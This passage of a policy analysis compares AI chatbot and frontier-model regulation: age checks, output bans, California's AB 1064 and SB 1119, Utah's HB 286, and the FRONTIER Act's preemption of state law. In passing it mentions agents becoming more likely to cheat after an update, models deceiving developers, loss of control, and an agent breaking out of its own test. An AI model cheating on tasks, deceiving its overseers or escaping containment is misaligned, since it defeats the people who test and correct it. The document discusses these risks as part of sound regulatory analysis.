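Age checks suit products that are acceptable for adults but harmful to children, such as a chatbot that plays a romantic partner. The proposed federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, relies on them most heavily. It would require companies to verify every user's age and bar minors from AI companions. It would also make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

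Age-check laws are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge in the United States than they used to be. Courts struck down most of the early ones, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites. A court might be less willing to accept age checks for a chatbot that only produces opinions, because the Texas decision concerned sexual material.

Critics also expect children to get around age checks. After Louisiana and other states required them for pornography, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Sanderson and Brennen fear the same with chatbots, since a child could turn to a foreign service or run a downloadable model with no safeguards. They also worry about privacy, because a company that checks ages may collect identity documents from everyone.

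The privacy objection has a fairly good reply. Companies in California and New York can avoid checking ages by giving every user the protected version. A company that checks ages in New York can't just accept a user's claim to be an adult, but it must offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and it must normally delete the information immediately.

The objection about evasion is harder to answer. Age checks may still protect the many children who won't try to get around them, but a law's supporters should measure where the others go. Age checks also don't protect adults, and at least three of the people who died in the first ChatGPT cases that the San Francisco court grouped together were adults.

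### Bans on particular outputs

A ban works well when an output has hardly any legitimate use. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the AI Act, fines for banned practices reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This harm is also easy to test for with photographs of consenting adults. (Testing for child sexual abuse material is much harder, because in most countries it is a crime to create it even for a test. Steel and colleagues left it out of their audit for legal reasons.)

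Software can't determine whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a company may have to refuse some harmless requests too, but that seems a minor drawback. A more serious one is that the ban will do little about downloadable models, which offenders can use instead and whose makers may be anonymous or outside Europe. The ban can still stop a popular product from making such images as easy to get as Grok did.

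Bans work less well on outputs whose harm depends on the user. Opponents of AB 1064 argued against the bill with the example of advice about healthy eating, which may help one teenager and worsen another's eating disorder.

### Testing before sale to children

AB 1064 began as a bill about testing. Contra Costa News' *Bauer-Kahan Introduces Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025) describes a version in which developers would classify their products by danger to children and evaluate the riskiest before and after release. The state would have kept a register of products and collected reports of harm. A nine-member board would have overseen the system, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, and products would have carried a label stating their risk level.

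The testing system would have cost money when California was short of funds, and the bill's author dropped it but kept a ban. The final bill, set out in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), prohibited offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or putting flattery ahead of the facts.

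Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it could lead to a total ban, and he added that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. Supporters said the bill covered only the worst behaviour. Newsom had a good case about the wording, because any chatbot is capable of a bad reply, and one failure in 100,000 conversations is enough to show it. The standard could even have discouraged testing, because a company that had found such a failure could hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

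Industry groups also objected on free-speech grounds. CCIA's *Floor Alert on CA AB 1064* (2025) compared the bill to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2011. A duty to test is easier to defend because it doesn't forbid a company from expressing any particular idea.

SB 1119 brought some of the testing back. Common Sense Media and OpenAI had planned to put a chatbot law to California's voters, but dropped the plan after other child-safety groups objected. The legislature then took up parts of their proposal (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026)). From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must reduce the risks it finds. If it uses only public benchmarks for the assessment, it must explain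 why.

But although the law requires a company to summarise its results, it sets no failure rate that would bar the company from releasing the product. Independent auditors will mainly check the company's policies and testing records, and don't have to test the chatbot themselves. The first audits aren't due until 2029. A version from June 2026 would have required yearly audits and let researchers study the data, whereas the final law requires an audit every two years and gives the public only a summary.

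Smaller companies complained about the cost, so those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. This spares start-ups but also most companion apps. A short test that every company had to pass would be a better compromise. Running a few hundred crisis prompts would cost much less than a full audit and would expose the worst products.

China's draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025, would have required a safety assessment for any service with 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The EU's strictest platform rules start at 45 million monthly users. A threshold of 100,000 would cover many companion apps. Chinese regulators also use such assessments to control political content, but other countries have no reason to copy that practice.

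If good tests don't exist yet, a government can also keep a product off the market temporarily. California has put a four-year ban on the sale of toys with built-in chatbots for children under 16. The ban hurts companies whose toys are safe, but small children can't report that a toy is behaving strangely, and few families depend on these toys.

### Rules for automated decisions

People harmed by automated decisions often don't know that software was involved, so rules for these systems put duties on whoever builds or uses them.

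California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Business groups complained that its definitions were too broad or missing, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). But the central rule is clear enough, since an employer can comply by having a person make the decision.

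The more serious doubt is whether that person will make any difference. A manager who approves every recommendation in ten seconds is not exercising judgement. An employer could test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the manager catches.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems would do more. Before selling a system, developers will have to test it against performance measures they set in advance, and design it so that people can oversee it. For most uses, including hiring, developers will judge their own compliance. In response to objections about the burden on businesses, the EU has postponed the rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

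Companies already have the records to test many of these systems, though they may well need time to prepare. Researchers exposed the sepsis tool's failures using only one hospital system's past data. While companies prepare, discrimination law still applies to hiring software, but an applicant has to suspect the software before a lawyer can ask how it works.

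## Can one law cover both?

A legislature can address both kinds of harm with one law that has two sets of duties, or with a separate law for each. In a federal country, a national law can also cover frontier models and leave consumer harms to the states. Utah tried the combined law in early 2026, California and New York passed separate ones, and Congress is considering the national law.

### Utah's combined bill

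Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote Utah's HB 286. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that he told the story of Adam Raine when he presented the bill in January. The bill applied mainly to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million that had trained a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. The revised text of 28 January, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), called for two plans from these companies.

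| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Who needs one** | Every company in the group | Those that run a chatbot with at least 1 million monthly users that minors are likely to use |
| **Harm it must address** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Death, injury or severe emotional distress of a minor |
| **Before release** | Publish a summary of the tests for catastrophic risk | Publish a summary of the tests for risks to children |
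| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |

Both kinds of incident report would have gone to the same state office. The bill was also better than California's SB 53 in two ways. It covered harm to a single child, so individual deaths would have counted, at least among minors. It also covered a loss of control that hurt nobody but showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so Utah could probably have demanded a report on the attack on Hugging Face.

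But the child protection plan applied only to frontier developers that ran the chatbot themselves. Character.AI had about 12 million users, but it almost certainly earned far too little to meet the revenue test. An app that rented its model from OpenAI would also have been exempt. The 24-hour reporting deadline didn't cover harm to children, so a company that caught its chatbot encouraging a child's suicide would have had 15 days to tell the state.

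The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in June, so he could try again in the Senate in 2027.

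The defeat is weak evidence against combining the duties, because the administration was fighting state AI laws in general. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. But the defeat shows the political risk of a combined bill, since the child protection plan failed along with the rest. In California, SB 53 stayed in force when the governor vetoed AB 1064, because they were separate measures. Fiefia apparently didn't expect HB 286 to cover everything, since Deseret News (2026) reported in January that he was preparing another bill on how minors use chatbots.

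### What the two sets of duties could share

A company that builds frontier models and also runs a popular chatbot has one management team and one set of internal records. In a single visit, an auditor can check for both kinds of harm whether anyone reads safety alerts and whether managers released a product before its tests were finished. A single audit would cost the company less than two, and the auditor would be harder to mislead because they would see more of the company.

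Shared incident reports might also reveal connections between harms. Suppose a model update makes a chatbot more flattering and makes agents built on the same model more likely to cheat. A child-safety office would see only the flattery, and a cybersecurity office only the cheating. An office that received both reports could at least ask whether the update caused both.

The other argument for a combined law is that separate laws leave gaps, which is part of Brundage's worry about a patchwork of laws. Transformer gives the example of a ban on offering children chatbots that are good at forming emotional bonds, which would do little for adults and less about wider dangers. A patchwork can also subject companies to conflicting rules, such as those in New York and California on what a chatbot may remember about a minor.

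The main argument for separate laws is that capability tests and product tests need different experts and evidence, so a general duty to "assess risks" would be too vague for either. Legislators who already have enough evidence to require a crisis test for chatbots also shouldn't have to wait until they agree about loss of control.

Large bills are also slow. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but even after the split, none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

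A combined law therefore makes most sense for the few companies that pose both kinds of risk. A small companion app has no frontier audit to share. Utah could have covered such apps by applying the child protection plan to any chatbot with a million monthly users, whoever built the model.

### A national frontier law with exceptions

For three years, the Great American AI Act would also have preempted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. Development meant anything a developer did before deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that state laws on companion chatbots would survive.

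A line based on timing is awkward for product tests, though. A state could have punished a chatbot's bad replies after release, but a company might have argued that requiring tests before release regulated the chatbot's development. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft.

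The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, draws the line by subject instead. Besides its own safety duties, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a clause that would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- telling the public or the state how they manage catastrophic risks
- having outsiders audit that work
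- reporting safety incidents to the government

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could help enforce the federal ones by choosing to receive reports and by suing for penalties.

The bill's sponsors argue that the country needs a national law because AI's risks "don't stop at state lines" (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). This argument works well for catastrophic risks, since an epidemic that began in Utah would reach Nevada. It also works fairly well for chatbots, which are the same product in every state.

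Under the bill's four exceptions to the ban, states could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate those who deploy or use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own use of AI. Whether a rule addresses frontier risks or consumer harms would then affect who has the authority to make it, as well as which tests are worth running. A company that disliked a state law would have reason to call it a frontier safety law, and the state would have reason to call it child protection.

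The line would have split a combined law like Utah's HB 286. Utah could have kept the child protection plan but couldn't have enforced the public safety plan. Reports about children would have gone to the state office and reports of rogue agents to the U.S. Commerce Department, so nobody would have had the combined record that is one of the best reasons for a combined law.

### The adults in between

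The exception for minors has a strange effect on adults. The bill's limits on transparency and audit rules refer to catastrophic risks, but its description of incident reporting also includes the "material failure of a safety mitigation", with no mention of catastrophe.

| What a state might require | Could it do so under the July bill? |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes its plan for catastrophic risks | No |
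| A developer reports that its chatbot's suicide safeguards failed a 17-year-old | Yes |
| A developer reports that the same safeguards failed a 19-year-old | Perhaps not |
| An employer tells applicants that software screened them | Yes |

A court might allow the report about the 19-year-old. The heading of that part of the bill refers to "frontier AI" incidents, so a judge could read that part as covering only catastrophic ones. The state could also argue that it was regulating OpenAI as the deployer of ChatGPT. But the exception for deployers applies only if the state puts no duties on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release models, and OpenAI is also a developer.

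If the state lost, federal law wouldn't fill the gap. Developers would have to report to Washington only theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophe, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by the model. Neither the state's list nor the federal one would include a chatbot drawing an adult further into a delusion.

The gap could be wider still, because the bill's federal duties apply only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, and many of those duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The ban on state rules covers duties placed on anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model. Read literally, it could stop a state from requiring a small companion-app company that had trained its own model to report incidents involving adult users, even though the company would have no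 federal duties under the bill.

Adults could still sue, and a state could still use consumer-protection law on their behalf, but both usually happen after an injury. The state would lose the power to demand the reports that might help prevent another injury. This loss is partly theoretical, since most new state chatbot rules are about children.

Adults are probably left out for political reasons, not because chatbots are known to be safe for them. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* suggests that a federal ceiling may be very hard to set for children because states have already passed so many laws to protect them. Adults harmed by chatbots have no comparable body of law for Congress to preserve.

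### The November rewrite

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text wasn't out. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him in the new Congress.

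A federal floor would probably close the gap for adults, because a state that required more reports than federal law would normally be more protective. It would also let California keep improving SB 53. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody has to decide what "more protective" means. Suppose federal law gave companies 15 days to report any loss of control, while a state gave them 24 hours but only if someone was hurt. The state's rule would be faster but narrower, so whether it counted as more protective might depend on whether a court compared the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

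A floor also removes much of the benefit of a national law for companies, since they would still have to follow the strictest states' laws. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its assumptions.

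The July bill would have given large developers up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, but its clause preempting state laws has no matching delay. As written, SB 53 could lapse months before anything replaced it. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute otherwise praised the bill but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which seems an easy change to make.

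### One agency with an interest in both

Some of this overlap already exists without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer agency, questioned seven companies about chatbots and children in 2025 and is also investigating the conduct of frontier AI companies. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that this second inquiry included Anthropic and OpenAI.

The FTC can address both kinds of risk because its powers cover almost any kind of unfair or deceptive business practice. If a company falsely tells customers that it keeps dangerous agents contained, the agency can treat that much like a false claim about parental controls. It is less suited to judging how much a model would help someone make a weapon, because that judgment requires scientists and classified knowledge. A consumer agency could therefore check whether a frontier company keeps its promises, while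 another body decides what those promises should be.

But the FTC isn't a dependable ally of the states. In July it voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

### The comparison with medicines

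Drug regulation shows how one system can deal with dangers before and after sale. A company tests a drug on a growing number of people, and a regulator decides whether its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular illness. Once the drug is on sale, doctors and manufacturers report side effects, and the regulator can change the warnings or withdraw the drug.

Both stages are necessary because trials are too small to find rare harms. By the rule of three, if 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a certain side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be 1 in 1,000. Some harms also take time to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

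This part of the comparison carries over well to chatbots. Testing a chatbot on a few hundred crisis prompts before release would show whether it fails often, and reports from real use would catch rarer failures and those that develop slowly, such as dependence. Companies would have to send those reports to a regulator, as drug makers do.

The comparison with drugs works less well when products change often. An approved pill stays the same, but a chatbot may be different within a week. If a review took 30 days and the product changed weekly, the regulator would always be about four versions behind. The annual flu vaccine offers a possible way around this. Manufacturers change the strains every year without repeating the full trials, because the rest of the product and the manufacturing process stay the same.

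AI developers can't rely on that assumption, because an update can make a chatbot safer in one way and more dangerous in another, as Google's did during the McGill audit. A sensible rule would require a fixed set of quick tests after every update and a full assessment after a large one. The law would then have to define "large". The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed "that necessitates" a new assessment. This definition is partly circular, and the bill leaves the criteria to a later regulation.

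A general-purpose model also has no single intended use. A drug regulator can accept hair loss from a cancer drug and reject it from a cold remedy because it knows what each is for. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors judge whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Like drug regulators, they must weigh benefits against risks, but they must do it for every use at once, and nobody has a good way to add up the benefits. Tests for specific harms to particular groups, such as harmful replies to teenagers in crisis, avoid this problem because they don't require judging the model as a whole.

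Monitoring after sale is also a poor way to learn about catastrophic risk. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the early cases warn everyone else. By the time an engineered pathogen has its first victims, a warning might come too late. Most of the safety work on such dangers therefore has to happen before release. If an agent can break out of its own test, most of that work has to happen before the test begins.
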